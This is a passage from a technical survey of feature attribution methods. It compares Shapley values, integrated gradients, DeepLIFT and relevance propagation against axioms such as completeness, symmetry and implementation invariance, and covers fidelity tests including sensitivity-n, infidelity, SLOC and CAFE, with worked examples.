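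With $v_a$, a feature gets a zero share exactly when it is irrelevant. Fixing more features can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so each feature contributes either 0 or 1 when it joins a set. If a feature ever contributes 1, it made an insufficient set sufficient, so it must belong to some abductive explanation. A third value function is based on whether changing only the features in $S$ could alter the prediction, and Létoffé and colleagues prove that it gives the same shares.

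There is no such guarantee for $v_s$, as the switch shows.

| Value function | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Share of the switch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $v_s$ | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $v_a$ | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1 |

When a model outputs only 0 or 1 and currently outputs 1, "the same prediction" means "output 1", so $v_s$ produces the original shares, with the same faults.

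It is easy to compute, because one can replace the classifier by $\sigma$ and run the existing SHAP software. Létoffé and colleagues call this method sSHAP. They compared it with ordinary SHAP on six decision trees, counting the inputs for which an irrelevant feature received a larger absolute share than a relevant one. This happened for 43 of 112 inputs with SHAP and for none with sSHAP. But the trees came from the earlier collection of counterexamples and had more than two output values, the case where $v_s$ helps most. The proof for functions that output 0 or 1 rules out a general guarantee.

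For certain logical circuits, algorithms can compute ordinary Shapley values in polynomial time, but computing the shares for $v_a$ is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it. The computation is easy given a list of the model's outputs for every possible input, but making that list is feasible only for very small models. *The Explanation Game* (2025) nevertheless builds its new SHAP scores on $v_a$ and imposes few restrictions on the type of model.

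The corrected shares are also complete in a different sense. For $v_a$, they sum to 1 if some input would change the prediction. They no longer add up to the change in the model's output or have its units, and none can be negative.

Suppose the bank approves applicants who score at least 50 on the linear credit score from earlier, so the applicant with 54 points is approved. A low enough income alone could bring the score below 50, and so could more missed payments or fewer years in the job. Approval is guaranteed only if all three features keep their values, so $v_a$ gives each a third. These shares correctly show that all three features are relevant, but they don't show that income added 10 points while missed payments subtracted 6.

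## Which axioms make the shares unique, and do they make them right?

Completeness fixes only the sum of the shares, which leaves all but one of them open, so researchers usually add further axioms to determine the rest. An axiom constrains a method across many models and inputs, so it can rule out a method whose result for any single prediction looks acceptable. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they couldn't think of an empirical test that could distinguish a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from artefacts of perturbing the data. Some sets of axioms are satisfied by exactly one method, but different sets select different methods, so being the only method that satisfies some reasonable axioms doesn't make a method's shares right.

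### Dummy features, linearity and symmetry

The dummy axiom gives every dummy feature a share of zero. Linearity requires the attribution of a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of their attributions. Together with completeness, these two axioms determine the shares in every model without interactions. In the linear credit score, the income term can be treated as a separate model in which the other two features are dummies. Their shares are zero, so by completeness income receives the term's whole change of 10 points. The same argument gives −6 to missed payments and 4 to years in the job. By linearity, adding the attributions for the three terms gives the attribution for the full score.

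Of the five earlier ways of dividing the 8 points, only this one satisfies all the axioms. Equal shares violate the dummy axiom, because a fourth feature that the formula ignored would also get a share. Dividing in proportion to size, ignoring signs, violates linearity. If we explain the income term and the missed-payments term separately, income gets 10 and missed payments get −6. Linearity requires the same shares when we explain the sum of the two terms, but this method gives 2.5 and 1.5.

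These axioms don't determine how to divide a product such as $x_1 x_2$. The symmetry axiom requires two features to receive equal shares if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, this excludes the attribution $(1, 0)$ and leaves only one half each. For the loan formula $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(3, 1)$, the axiom has no effect because the two input values differ.

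Sundararajan and colleagues call the dummy axiom sensitivity(b). Their sensitivity(a) requires that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature gets a nonzero share. This excludes the zero that the plain gradient gives a saturated feature, as well as assigning the whole change to a feature that didn't change. The requirement is weak, because a share of 1% for the feature responsible for the entire change would satisfy it.

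### Changes of unit and of implementation

Affine scale invariance requires the shares to stay the same when one changes a feature's unit or zero point and adjusts the model, input and baseline to match. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of recording temperature in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit. The axiom excludes, for instance, the rule that rescales the gradient of the credit score to sum to 8. With income in thousands of dollars, that rule gave −8, 48 and −32. With income in dollars, the slope for income is a thousand times smaller and the shares become approximately 0, 24 and −16, so changing the unit of income halves the share of missed payments.

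Implementation invariance, which the z+ rule violates, rules out different attributions for networks that compute the same function. Training can reach different parameters that produce the same function, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for attributions to depend on such an accident. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy the axiom automatically because they use only the function. DeepLIFT does not. For non-negative inputs, these two networks compute the same function:

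$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1), \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 1) - x_2\big).$$

At $(2, 2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, $p$ and $q$ both output 1. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives $(2, -1)$ for $p$ and $(3, -2)$ for $q$, while integrated gradients gives $(2, -1)$ for both.

A method whose shares depend on how the network is written can also break the dummy and symmetry axioms. The network $p - q$ always outputs zero, so both features are dummies, yet the Rescale rule gives them −1 and 1. Adding $p - q$ to the model $x_1 + x_2$ doesn't change any output, and the two features still play identical roles, but their shares change from $(2, 2)$ to $(1, 3)$.

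### Shapley's uniqueness theorem

Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the dummy axiom and linearity for every value function. The proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, uses simple value functions called unanimity games. The unanimity game for a group $T$ has the value 1 if every member of $T$ is present and 0 otherwise.

1. Features outside $T$ never change the value, so the dummy axiom gives them zero.
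2. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares.
3. The shares must sum to 1, so each member gets $1/|T|$.
4. Every value function that is zero for the empty set is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity determines all its shares.

The weights in the last step are the Harsanyi dividends, so for the study room these steps give the same Shapley values as before.

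*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes the Shapley value as the overlap of two larger families. Random-order values average each feature's marginal contribution over the orders in which features can join, and may weight some orders more than others. They always sum to the total but may not treat features alike. Cardinal-probabilistic values weight a marginal contribution only by the size of the set the feature joins, so they treat features alike, but they may not sum to the total. Leave-one-out effects belong to this second family, with all the weight on the largest sets. They satisfy every one of Shapley's axioms except efficiency, so efficiency is the only axiom that separates them from the Shapley value.

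Other theorems replace linearity with consistency, also known as monotonicity. Consistency requires that if a feature's marginal contribution to every set is at least as large in one model as in another, its share must be at least as large too. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) states that efficiency, monotonicity and missingness, a version of the dummy axiom, determine the Shapley values. These three axioms are not enough as stated, because they also allow a method that always adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with its marginal contribution. That method gives the whole of $x_1 x_2$ to whichever feature comes second. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) excludes such a method by including a restricted form of symmetry in its uniqueness theorem.

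All these theorems concern the value function, so symmetry, like the dummy axiom, can fail for the model itself. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* gives an example. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, where the features are independent and each is 1 or 2. The first feature is 2 with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. At $(2, 2)$, the shares are $1 - p$ and $1 - q$. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, they are 0.1 and 0.9, although the function is symmetric and the two feature values are equal.

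Janzing and colleagues don't regard this as a fault, because a value farther from its mean does contribute more to the output's distance from its mean. Lundstrom and colleagues' version of symmetry for distributions of baselines supports this view. It requires equal shares only if swapping the two features' baseline values leaves the distribution unchanged, which here means $p = q$.

### Mixtures of paths

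Shapley's theorem covers features that are either present or absent. For features that vary continuously, the central result comes from Eric Friedman's 2004 work on cost sharing. He proved that every rule satisfying completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom is a mixture of monotone path methods. A path is monotone if no feature moves away from its final value, and a mixture averages the shares from several such paths. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a single baseline belong to this class.

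Sundararajan and colleagues applied Friedman's theorem to neural networks, but the theorem assumes, as in cost sharing, that costs never decrease and shares are never negative. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the result fails without these assumptions, because attributions along paths that double back also satisfy the axioms.

Such paths can produce extreme shares. For $x_1 x_2$, one path from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ first goes once around the unit square, through $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ back to $(0, 0)$, and then follows the straight line to $(1, 1)$. On the lap, the share of $x_2$ grows by 1 because $x_2$ rises while $x_1 = 1$, and the share of $x_1$ drops by 1 because $x_1$ falls while $x_2 = 1$. The straight line adds 0.5 to each share, giving $(-0.5, 1.5)$. Each further lap moves another unit from $x_1$ to $x_2$. The method still satisfies completeness, linearity,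 the dummy axiom and implementation invariance for any number of laps.

Lundstrom and colleagues exclude these paths with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no share be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. Only mixtures of monotone paths then remain. To prove this, they reduce the problem to Friedman's setting. A smooth function has bounded slopes between the baseline and the input, so adding a steep enough linear function produces a function that never decreases, and Friedman's theorem applies to the sum. Every path method gives the linear function the same shares, so subtracting them leaves the shares of the original function. The result extends to networks with ReLUs, provided the paths don't run along the kinks where the gradient is undefined.

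Whether a similar statement holds without non-decreasing positivity is still open. Lundstrom and colleagues conjecture that the other axioms allow only mixtures of paths of bounded length, monotone or not, but they have not proved it.

Even with the additional axiom, many attributions still satisfy all the axioms. Monotone paths can divide $x_1 x_2$ between its features in any proportion, so for this function the axioms rule out only negative shares.

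### What singles out the straight line?

Sundararajan and colleagues then argued that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) refutes this with a path method that deviates from the straight line only where symmetry doesn't apply. With two features, for example, a method could follow the straight line when both have the same input value and the same baseline value, and otherwise change $x_2$ first. For the loan formula at $(3, 1)$, this method gives $(1, 0)$, while integrated gradients gives $(0, 1)$. The paper describes the counterexample as artificial and not a reason to abandon straight lines.

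Affine scale invariance extends the symmetry argument to inputs whose features have unequal values. If we measure $x_1$ in units three times as large, the input $(3, 1)$ becomes $(1, 1)$, with the same baseline. The shares must stay the same, so the path to $(3, 1)$ must be a stretched copy of the path to $(1, 1)$. At $(1, 1)$ the two features have equal values, so symmetry forces the path to be straight. Stretching a straight path leaves it straight, so the path to $(3, 1)$ is straight too.

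This is one of four characterisations that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove for integrated gradients.

| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
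| All methods with a baseline, for functions with convergent Taylor series | A fixed division of products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

Shapley values satisfy both axioms, but the first row doesn't cover them because they use many paths.

Proportionality, in the second row, does exclude them. When the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, it requires shares proportional to the features' values. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at $(3, 1)$ meets both conditions and outputs 3, so the shares must be $(2.25, 0.75)$. Integrated gradients gives these shares, but the Shapley values are $(2.5, 0.5)$. The axiom comes from cost sharing, where investors in the same fund can expect returns in proportion to what they paid in.

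Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible there than in machine learning, and that its suitability depends on the application. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) considers it desirable in computer vision, where all the features are pixels. But under proportionality, a pixel twice as bright gets twice the share in such a model, which is close to the bias towards white pixels that Deng and colleagues criticised.

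Symmetric monotonicity compares shares per unit of change. If the output of one model rises at least as steeply with $x_j$ as the output of the same or another model does with $x_i$, everywhere between the baseline and the input, then $x_j$ must get at least as large a share per unit. In the neuron above, the two slopes are equal everywhere, so the shares per unit must also be equal. Integrated gradients gives both features 0.75 per unit, but the Shapley values give 0.83 and 0.5. *Explaining Risks* (2025) reports that Shapley values with a single baseline satisfy symmetric monotonicity only for comparisons of a feature with itself. For networks with ReLUs, the third characterisation also needs either non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that doesn't use derivatives.

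The last characterisation starts with products of powers of the inputs and requires each product to be divided among its inputs in proportion to their exponents. A continuity axiom then requires the shares for the function's Taylor polynomials to converge to the shares for the function itself as terms are added. For ReLU networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that if ReLU is replaced by smoother and smoother approximations that converge to it, the integrated gradients converge to those of the original network, provided the straight line from the baseline to the input avoids the kinks.

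### Two unique answers for one model

The function $f = x_1 x_2^2$ at $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ shows what these theorems decide. Along the straight line, both features equal $\alpha$, so the integrated gradients are

$$a_1 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac13, \qquad a_2 = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac23.$$

Because $f(1, 0) = f(0, 1) = 0$, whichever feature is added last gets the whole output, and averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Both pairs of attributions sum to 1, and each method is the only one that satisfies its own set of axioms.

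Consistency requires the second answer, because $x_1 x_2^2$ has the same marginal contributions as $x_1 x_2$, whose shares are equal by symmetry. The fixed division of powers requires the first, because $x_2$ enters the product twice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend this division with a more extreme case, $x_1^{100} x_2$ with both features 2 units above a baseline of zero. They call an equal split "naive" and say that a 100 to 1 split "appears equitable", which are judgements about fairness.

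The disagreement also depends on which variables the data contain. Suppose $f$ is the price of a square plot of land, with $x_1$ the price per square metre and $x_2$ the length of a side. Integrated gradients attributes two thirds of the price to the size of the plot. If the data contain the area $u = x_2^2$ instead, the model is $x_1 u$ and size gets one half, though the plot and its price are the same. Affine scale invariance doesn't prevent this, since it covers only changes of unit and zero point, not squaring. The Shapley values are one half in both versions.

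Integrated gradients can violate demand monotonicity, which requires that a feature's share not fall when its value rises, provided that the output never decreases with that feature. In the loan formula, with collateral of 1 and a zero baseline, an applicant whose income supports a loan of 0.5 gets integrated gradients of $(0.5, 0)$. If income rises to support a loan of 3, they become $(0, 1)$, so income's share falls from 0.5 to 0. Its Shapley value rises from 0.25 to 0.5. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* lists demand monotonicity as a property of Shapley values alone, and proportionality as a property of integrated gradients.

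None of this concerns how $x_1 x_2^2$ responds to small changes at $(1, 1)$. The output rises twice as fast with $x_2$ as with $x_1$ there, which matches the integrated gradients, but the match is specific to this formula. Adding the term $4x_1(1 - x_1)$, which is zero when $x_1$ is 0 or 1, leaves both pairs of shares unchanged but changes the slope for $x_1$ at the input from 1 to −3. A small increase in $x_1$ then lowers the output, while both methods still give $x_1$ a positive share. Both methods are complete and linear, so the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to both.

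The two sets of axioms also do not differ over the leave-one-out effects. Resetting either feature of $x_1 x_2^2$ lowers the output by 1, but neither pair of shares assigns 1 to each feature.

### The four methods compared

The table below shows which of the common axioms each method satisfies, with Shapley values computed from a single baseline.

| Axiom | Shapley values | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | Relevance propagation |
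|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | yes | yes | yes | if the rule conserves relevance |
| Sensitivity(a) | yes | yes | yes | depends on the rule |
| Dummy | yes | yes | depends on the network | depends on the rule |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | depends on the network | no |
| Linearity | yes | yes | yes | depends on the rule |
| Implementation invariance | yes | yes | no | no |
| Consistency | yes | no | no | no |

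Most entries follow a larger matrix by Sarpong and Commey, but some differ. Their matrix marks implementation invariance as conditional for DeepLIFT and relevance propagation. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, like Sundararajan and colleagues, find that both methods violate it, and $p$ and $q$ confirm this for DeepLIFT. The matrix also marks DeepLIFT as always satisfying the dummy and symmetry axioms. That is true for features that play no part in the network's calculations, but not for $p - q$.

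Finally, they say that relevance propagation satisfies linearity, but the z+ rule does not. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 297\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 297\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ at $(3, 1)$, explaining the three terms separately and adding the results gives $(3, 0)$, while applying the rule to the whole network gives $(0.03, 2.97)$.

Counting the entries would favour Shapley values, but the result depends on the choice of axioms. Adding proportionality and symmetric monotonicity would give integrated gradients two more advantages.

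### Does choosing the axioms decide the answer?

If each set of axioms leads to its own method, then choosing the axioms also determines the shares. Sarpong and Commey largely accept this objection. They argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. But they reply that stating the axioms turns a dispute that experiments can't resolve into a modelling decision that others can examine and reject.

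Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take a similar view of their own theorems. Research on cost sharing has shown that no method can have every desirable property, and they doubt that attribution has a single best method either. They suggest using the less common axioms to judge where integrated gradients is suitable. By that standard, it is easier to justify for a model that adds up sums of money than for one that combines income with missed payments. They also expect that properties appropriate in other settings would rule it out.

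The reply is more convincing for some axioms than for others. A method that violates the dummy axiom is wrong about the model, because it gives a share to a feature that anyone can vary without changing the output. The same is true of a method that violates sensitivity(a), which gives no share to the only feature that changed, even though resetting it reverses the whole change in output. But two people who know every output of $x_1 x_2^2$ can still disagree about consistency and proportionality, and running the model again would not settle the matter. Stating the choice tells readers which convention produced the shares, but gives them no evidence that the convention suits their purpose. For example, Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that Shapley's axioms do not by themselves make the values suitable for deciding which features to keep in a model.

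## Which axioms test the shares themselves?

Axioms such as symmetry and proportionality specify how to divide credit. Other proposals require the shares to predict the model's output for further inputs, which anyone can check by running the model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes such requirements as a series of choices. A test can change one feature at a time or a set of features, and can remove either that set or everything else. The attribution may then have to predict the size of the change in output, or only correlate with it. Completeness requires the shares to match the change in output for only one change to the input, replacing all of it with the baseline, so the obvious way to strengthen it is to require the same match for more changes.

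### Every subset of a given size

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* proposes sensitivity-n. An attribution satisfies it if, for every set $S$ of exactly $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with the features in } S \text{ reset}).$$

These are the subset equations from earlier, applied to removing features instead of inserting them and grouped by $n$, the number of features removed. When $n$ is the total number of features, the only such set is the full one, so the requirement is completeness. When $n = 1$, each share must equal its feature's leave-one-out effect.

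The study room example, where the score is $3 \cdot \text{book} + 2 \cdot \text{desk} \cdot \text{lamp} \cdot \text{book}$, shows how the required shares change with $n$.

| $n$ | Drops in the score | Shares of book, desk and lamp | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 2 and 2 | (5, 2, 2) | 9 |
| 2 | 5 for either pair with the book, 2 for desk and lamp | (4, 1, 1) | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | any that sum to 5 | 5 |

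Completeness leaves individual shares open, but a smaller $n$ fixes every share, because swapping one member of a set for another gives the difference between their shares. The shares it fixes depend on $n$, however, and here neither the first nor the second row satisfies completeness. With more features, sets of an intermediate size usually outnumber the features, and often no attribution satisfies all their equations.

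As with the insertion equations, sensitivity-n can hold for every $n$ at once only if the model has no interaction effects, as in a linear model or any other sum of one-feature functions. For other models, one has to choose an $n$. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) points out that large sets of features test whether the shares capture the features' joint importance, while small sets test the individual shares. The choice can change which parts of an image look important. In the sensitivity-n paper, covering an image with grey patches produced a map that focused on the main subject only if the patches were large.

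Since exact agreement is rarely possible, the paper measures the correlation between the summed shares and the drops in output, which is a much weaker test than the equation. In the credit score, the attribution $(110, -106, 4)$ is off by 100 points for two of its three features, but its correlation with the leave-one-out effects $(10, -6, 4)$ is 0.99. Correlation also ignores constant errors. In the study room, the Shapley values understate every drop by 1.33 for $n = 1$ and by 0.67 for $n = 2$, but they correlate perfectly with the drops in both cases. Equal shares do worse because their sums are the same for every set of a given size, so they can't correlate with the drops.

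### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues replace the correlation with a squared error and let the user choose the changes. Let $\phi_i$ be a score per unit of change, so that the share of feature $i$ is $a_i = \phi_i (x_i - x'_i)$. Let $I$ be a random perturbation that turns the input $x$ into $x - I$. The infidelity of $\phi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(I^\top \phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\right].$$

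The first term is the change in output that the attribution predicts, and the bracket is the actual change. If the only perturbation is $I = x - x'$, which takes the input all the way to the baseline, the formula becomes the squared difference between the sum of the shares and the change in output. Zero infidelity is then exactly completeness. Other perturbations have other optimal attributions:

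| Perturbation | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| The whole input to the baseline | Any complete attribution |
| A tiny change to one feature | The gradient |
| One feature to zero | Leave-one-out effects |
| Random subsets, with the Kernel SHAP weights | Shapley values |

The last row inherits the infinite weight that Kernel SHAP places on the full set, so it requires the total to be exact.

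Four attributions for the study room have the following infidelities when we remove all three objects, one object at random, or a non-empty set of objects chosen uniformly at random.

| Attribution | All three | One object | Any set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (3.67, 0.67, 0.67) | 0 | 1.78 | 0.95 |
| Equal shares (1.67, 1.67, 1.67) | 0 | 3.78 | 2.67 |
| Leave-one-out effects (5, 2, 2) | 16 | 0 | 4 |
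| (4, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |

Only the last two columns distinguish the Shapley values from equal shares. The attribution with the lowest infidelity in the last column sums to 6, so averaging over more changes again conflicts with completeness. Because the best attribution depends on the changes, Shanklin and colleagues specify the distribution of perturbations as part of the criterion.

The minimum comes from an ordinary least-squares fit of the changes in output to the changes in input:

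$$\phi^* = \left(\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\right)^{-1} \mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\big].$$

Yeh and colleagues write the last factor with the integrated gradients between $x - I$ and $x$, but any complete attribution of the change in output between those points would work. The optimum combines many complete attributions, one for each perturbation $I$, but need not be complete itself. If $I$ never varies, the matrix has no inverse and the minimum isn't unique, which again leaves all but one of the shares free.

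Sarpong and Commey state that methods satisfying completeness "in expectation" minimise infidelity. If this means that the prediction error averages to zero, it does not guarantee minimal infidelity, because positive and negative errors can cancel in an average just as they can in a sum. In the study room, with every non-empty set equally likely, the attribution $(6.5, 0, 0)$ has an average error of zero but an infidelity of 3, compared with 0.57 for the best attribution.

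Yeh and colleagues also propose adding random noise to the baseline, and call the result a robust variant of completeness. The noise also makes the best attribution unique. For very small noise of equal strength in every feature, the best attribution is the complete one whose scores per unit are closest to the gradient at the baseline. If we extend the study-room formula to fractional values, the gradient at the empty room is $(3, 0, 0)$. The best attribution then divides the remaining 2 points equally, which gives the Shapley values. If a model's slopes at the baseline were unusual, the shares would reflect those slopes.

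For images, Yeh and colleagues prefer to remove square patches, because removing scattered pixels destroys little information when their neighbours remain. They also define max-sensitivity, the largest change in an attribution when the input moves within a given radius. A constant attribution gets a perfect score, so max-sensitivity alone can't test whether the shares are right. Averaging an attribution over nearby inputs lowers its max-sensitivity and, under some conditions, its infidelity.

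### Soft local completeness

Weiss Haddad and colleagues turn the same idea into a method for producing attributions, called SLOC. A mask $m$ has a 1 for every pixel that stays visible and a 0 for every pixel replaced by the baseline, a black image. Let $r(m)$ be the class probability for the masked image minus the probability for the baseline. The completeness gap of the visible region is

$$r(m) - \sum_{i:\, m_i = 1} a_i.$$

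They illustrate the aim with a photograph of an owl. The model's response is 0.8 for the whole photograph and also for three versions with different parts masked. If the shares of the visible pixels have to sum to 0.8 in all four cases and no share can be negative, every pixel that is hidden in one of them must get zero. Only a central strip around the owl can then have nonzero shares. Weiss Haddad and colleagues call the assumptions behind this example unrealistic. In general, no attribution closes every gap, so SLOC minimises the squared gaps over a set $M$ of random masks:

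$$L = \frac{1}{2|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \frac{1}{|m|} \left(r(m) - \sum_{i:\, m_i = 1} a_i\right)^2,$$

where $|m|$ is the number of visible pixels. The division by $|m|$ gives each step of gradient descent a simple form. With a single mask and a step size of 1, every visible pixel receives an equal part of the gap, so one step closes the gap exactly. If the mask shows only one pixel, that pixel gets the whole correction. If it shows half of the image, there is no information about which of the visible pixels caused the response, so they share the correction equally.

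In the study room, starting from zero and using one mask at a time, the steps are:

| Visible objects | Response | Gap before the step | Shares after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5 | 5 | (1.67, 1.67, 1.67) |
| Desk and lamp | 0 | −3.33 | (1.67, 0, 0) |
| Book | 3 | 1.33 | (3, 0, 0) |
| All three | 5 | 2 | (3.67, 0.67, 0.67) |

The second step removes the credit equal division had given the desk and the lamp. The fourth gives some of it back and reopens the gap for the pair. SLOC therefore fits all its masks together, which produces a compromise. With all seven non-empty masks, the loss is smallest at $(3.17, 0.17, 0.17)$, which sums to 3.5 instead of 5. Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of equations but fixes the total, whereas SLOC treats the total as at most one equation among many.

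The full method builds its masks from patches, each visible with probability $p$, and takes 500 gradient steps. Its loss has two further terms, one favouring smooth maps and one favouring small shares. The term for small shares can pull the total further below the model's response. SLOC computes the responses once, before the optimisation, so it needs the model's outputs but no gradients through the model. Weiss Haddad and colleagues say that SLOC doesn't guarantee completeness.

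They compared SLOC with 14 other methods, though not every method works on every model. The models were two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet201, and two vision transformers, ViT-Base and ViT-Small. The main tests used 10,000 ImageNet images and 1,000 images from Pascal VOC, many of which contain several objects. Insertion tests measure how the prediction changes as pixels are revealed in order of importance, and deletion tests measure how it changes as pixels are removed in that order. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

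| Method | DenseNet201, ImageNet | ViT-Small, ImageNet | ViT-Small, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLOC, best map chosen by this score | 56.4 | 58.0 | 43.8 |
| SLOC, $p$ tuned for each image | 51.4 | 54.0 | 39.5 |
| SLOC, $p$ fixed for each model | 50.4 | 53.3 | 38.5 |
| LTX, which learns what to mask | 46.7 | 40.3 | 24.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 44.9 | – | – |
| DIX, which integrates over internal layers | 42.1 | 42.0 | 25.0 |
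| Extremal perturbations | 42.1 | 39.1 | 27.3 |
| RISE | 38.7 | 34.5 | 25.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.9 | – | – |

The version of SLOC in the first row has an unfair advantage because it selects each map by the score that the table reports. The other two versions don't, and they still lead by a clear margin, especially on the transformer. On DenseNet201, however, LTX, Grad-CAM and two of Grad-CAM's relatives do slightly better than the second version on one measure, the accuracy information curve.

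SLOC fits its shares to the model's responses to partly hidden images, and these tests also score those shares on partly hidden images. A good result therefore confirms that the fit carries over to other masks, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of change. Weiss Haddad and colleagues report the same trends with other baselines and add two tests of a different kind.

The FunnyBirds benchmark uses images of artificial birds with removable parts, and the models' training included images with parts removed. SLOC scores 0.78 overall on ResNet50, ahead of extremal perturbations (0.73) and integrated gradients (0.63). On ViT-Base it scores 0.88, barely ahead of DIX and another method at 0.87. A second test compares the maps with human outlines of the objects in 4,276 images. DIX overlaps much better with the outlines than SLOC does (0.66 against 0.56 on ResNet50), but a model may rely on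 only part of an object, so a faithful map need not fill the outline.

### Features that cancel

Suppose a hospital's model predicts a lower risk of death when a patient's temperature is normal, unless the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. Both features may then get a share of zero, as if neither had played a role. In *CAFE*, Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues (2023) want an attribution to reveal such conflicts.

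Their smallest example is a network for XNOR, a function of two binary inputs that outputs 1 if they are equal and 0 if they aren't. One can write it as

$$f = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

The output is 1 at both the input $(1, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, so the shares must sum to zero. Integrated gradients, gradient × input, relevance propagation, both DeepLIFT rules and Shapley values all give each feature zero. But resetting either feature alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, so these shares violate sensitivity-1.

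CAFE gives each feature two scores, one for its positive effects and one for its negative effects. A setting called conflict sensitivity determines how much of the cancelled effects these scores include. At its maximum of 1, each of the two features gets +1 and −1, and the constant in the output layer gets a separate score of 1. The features' scores still sum to 0, and the constant's score accounts for the output of 1, because CAFE compares the network with a version that has no constants and outputs 0 at the baseline.

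A second network shows how little the sum limits these scores. At $(2, 2)$ with baseline $(1, 1)$, the output rises by about 0.11.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −5.66 | 5.77 |
| CAFE, conflict sensitivity 0 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| CAFE, conflict sensitivity 1 | +49.16 and −0.05 | +0.16 and −49.16 |

Each row sums to 0.11. Dejl and colleagues object to the first row because $x_2$ only lowers the input to the network's activation function, so it could raise the output by at most 0.16 above its baseline. The numbers in the third row are much larger, but they measure the effect each feature would have if the other didn't oppose it.

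So conflict sensitivity is a setting the user chooses rather than an axiom that a method satisfies or violates. The conflicts it reveals are also between the inputs of a neuron, and may not exist in the function itself. For example, the same scores at the hidden neurons would give +1 and −1 to both features of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, even though this function always outputs zero.

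### Agreement with small changes

For differentiable classifiers, Potyka and colleagues define two requirements that concern only the neighbourhood of the input. Local qualitative faithfulness requires the output to rise with a feature whose score is positive, and to fall with a feature whose score is negative, for all sufficiently small changes. Local quantitative faithfulness requires the scores $s$ to predict the size of the change,

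$$f(x + h) = f(x) + h^\top s + e(h),$$

with an error $e(h)$ that shrinks faster than the change $h$ itself. This is the definition of a derivative, so the gradient satisfies it and nothing else does. The gradient also satisfies the qualitative requirement, and a method that satisfies it can never give a feature the opposite sign to its slope.

Completeness forces a positive share on the tent function's only feature, and qualitative faithfulness rules that share out, so the two requirements can't both hold for every model. Qualitative faithfulness alone is easy to satisfy, because it places no condition on scores of zero, so an attribution of all zeros passes. A stronger version requires the output to stay constant near the input whenever a score is zero. No attribution can satisfy it at the bottom of a valley, where the output rises in both directions.

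Potyka and colleagues tested four methods on logistic regression, where the weights give the direction and order of the features' effects. On three datasets, they computed the correlation between the ranking of features by weight and the ranking by each method's scores. The correlation was 1 for the gradient and at least 0.976 for LIME on every dataset, but only 0.17, −0.07 and 0.27 for SHAP. SHAP's shares also depend on how far each feature is from its average, so the low correlations don't show that the shares are wrong. In the linear credit score, the correct shares of 10, −6 and 4 put income first, while the weights of 0.5, −3 and 2 put years in the job first.

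### Changes the model has learned to handle

All the proposals so far rely on the model's output for a changed input, even if the model never saw anything similar in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines faithfulness by two conditions. Agreement requires that, for every input change in a stated family, the output change predicted by the attribution is within a tolerance $\xi$ of the actual one. Validity requires that the model's training covered that family of input changes.

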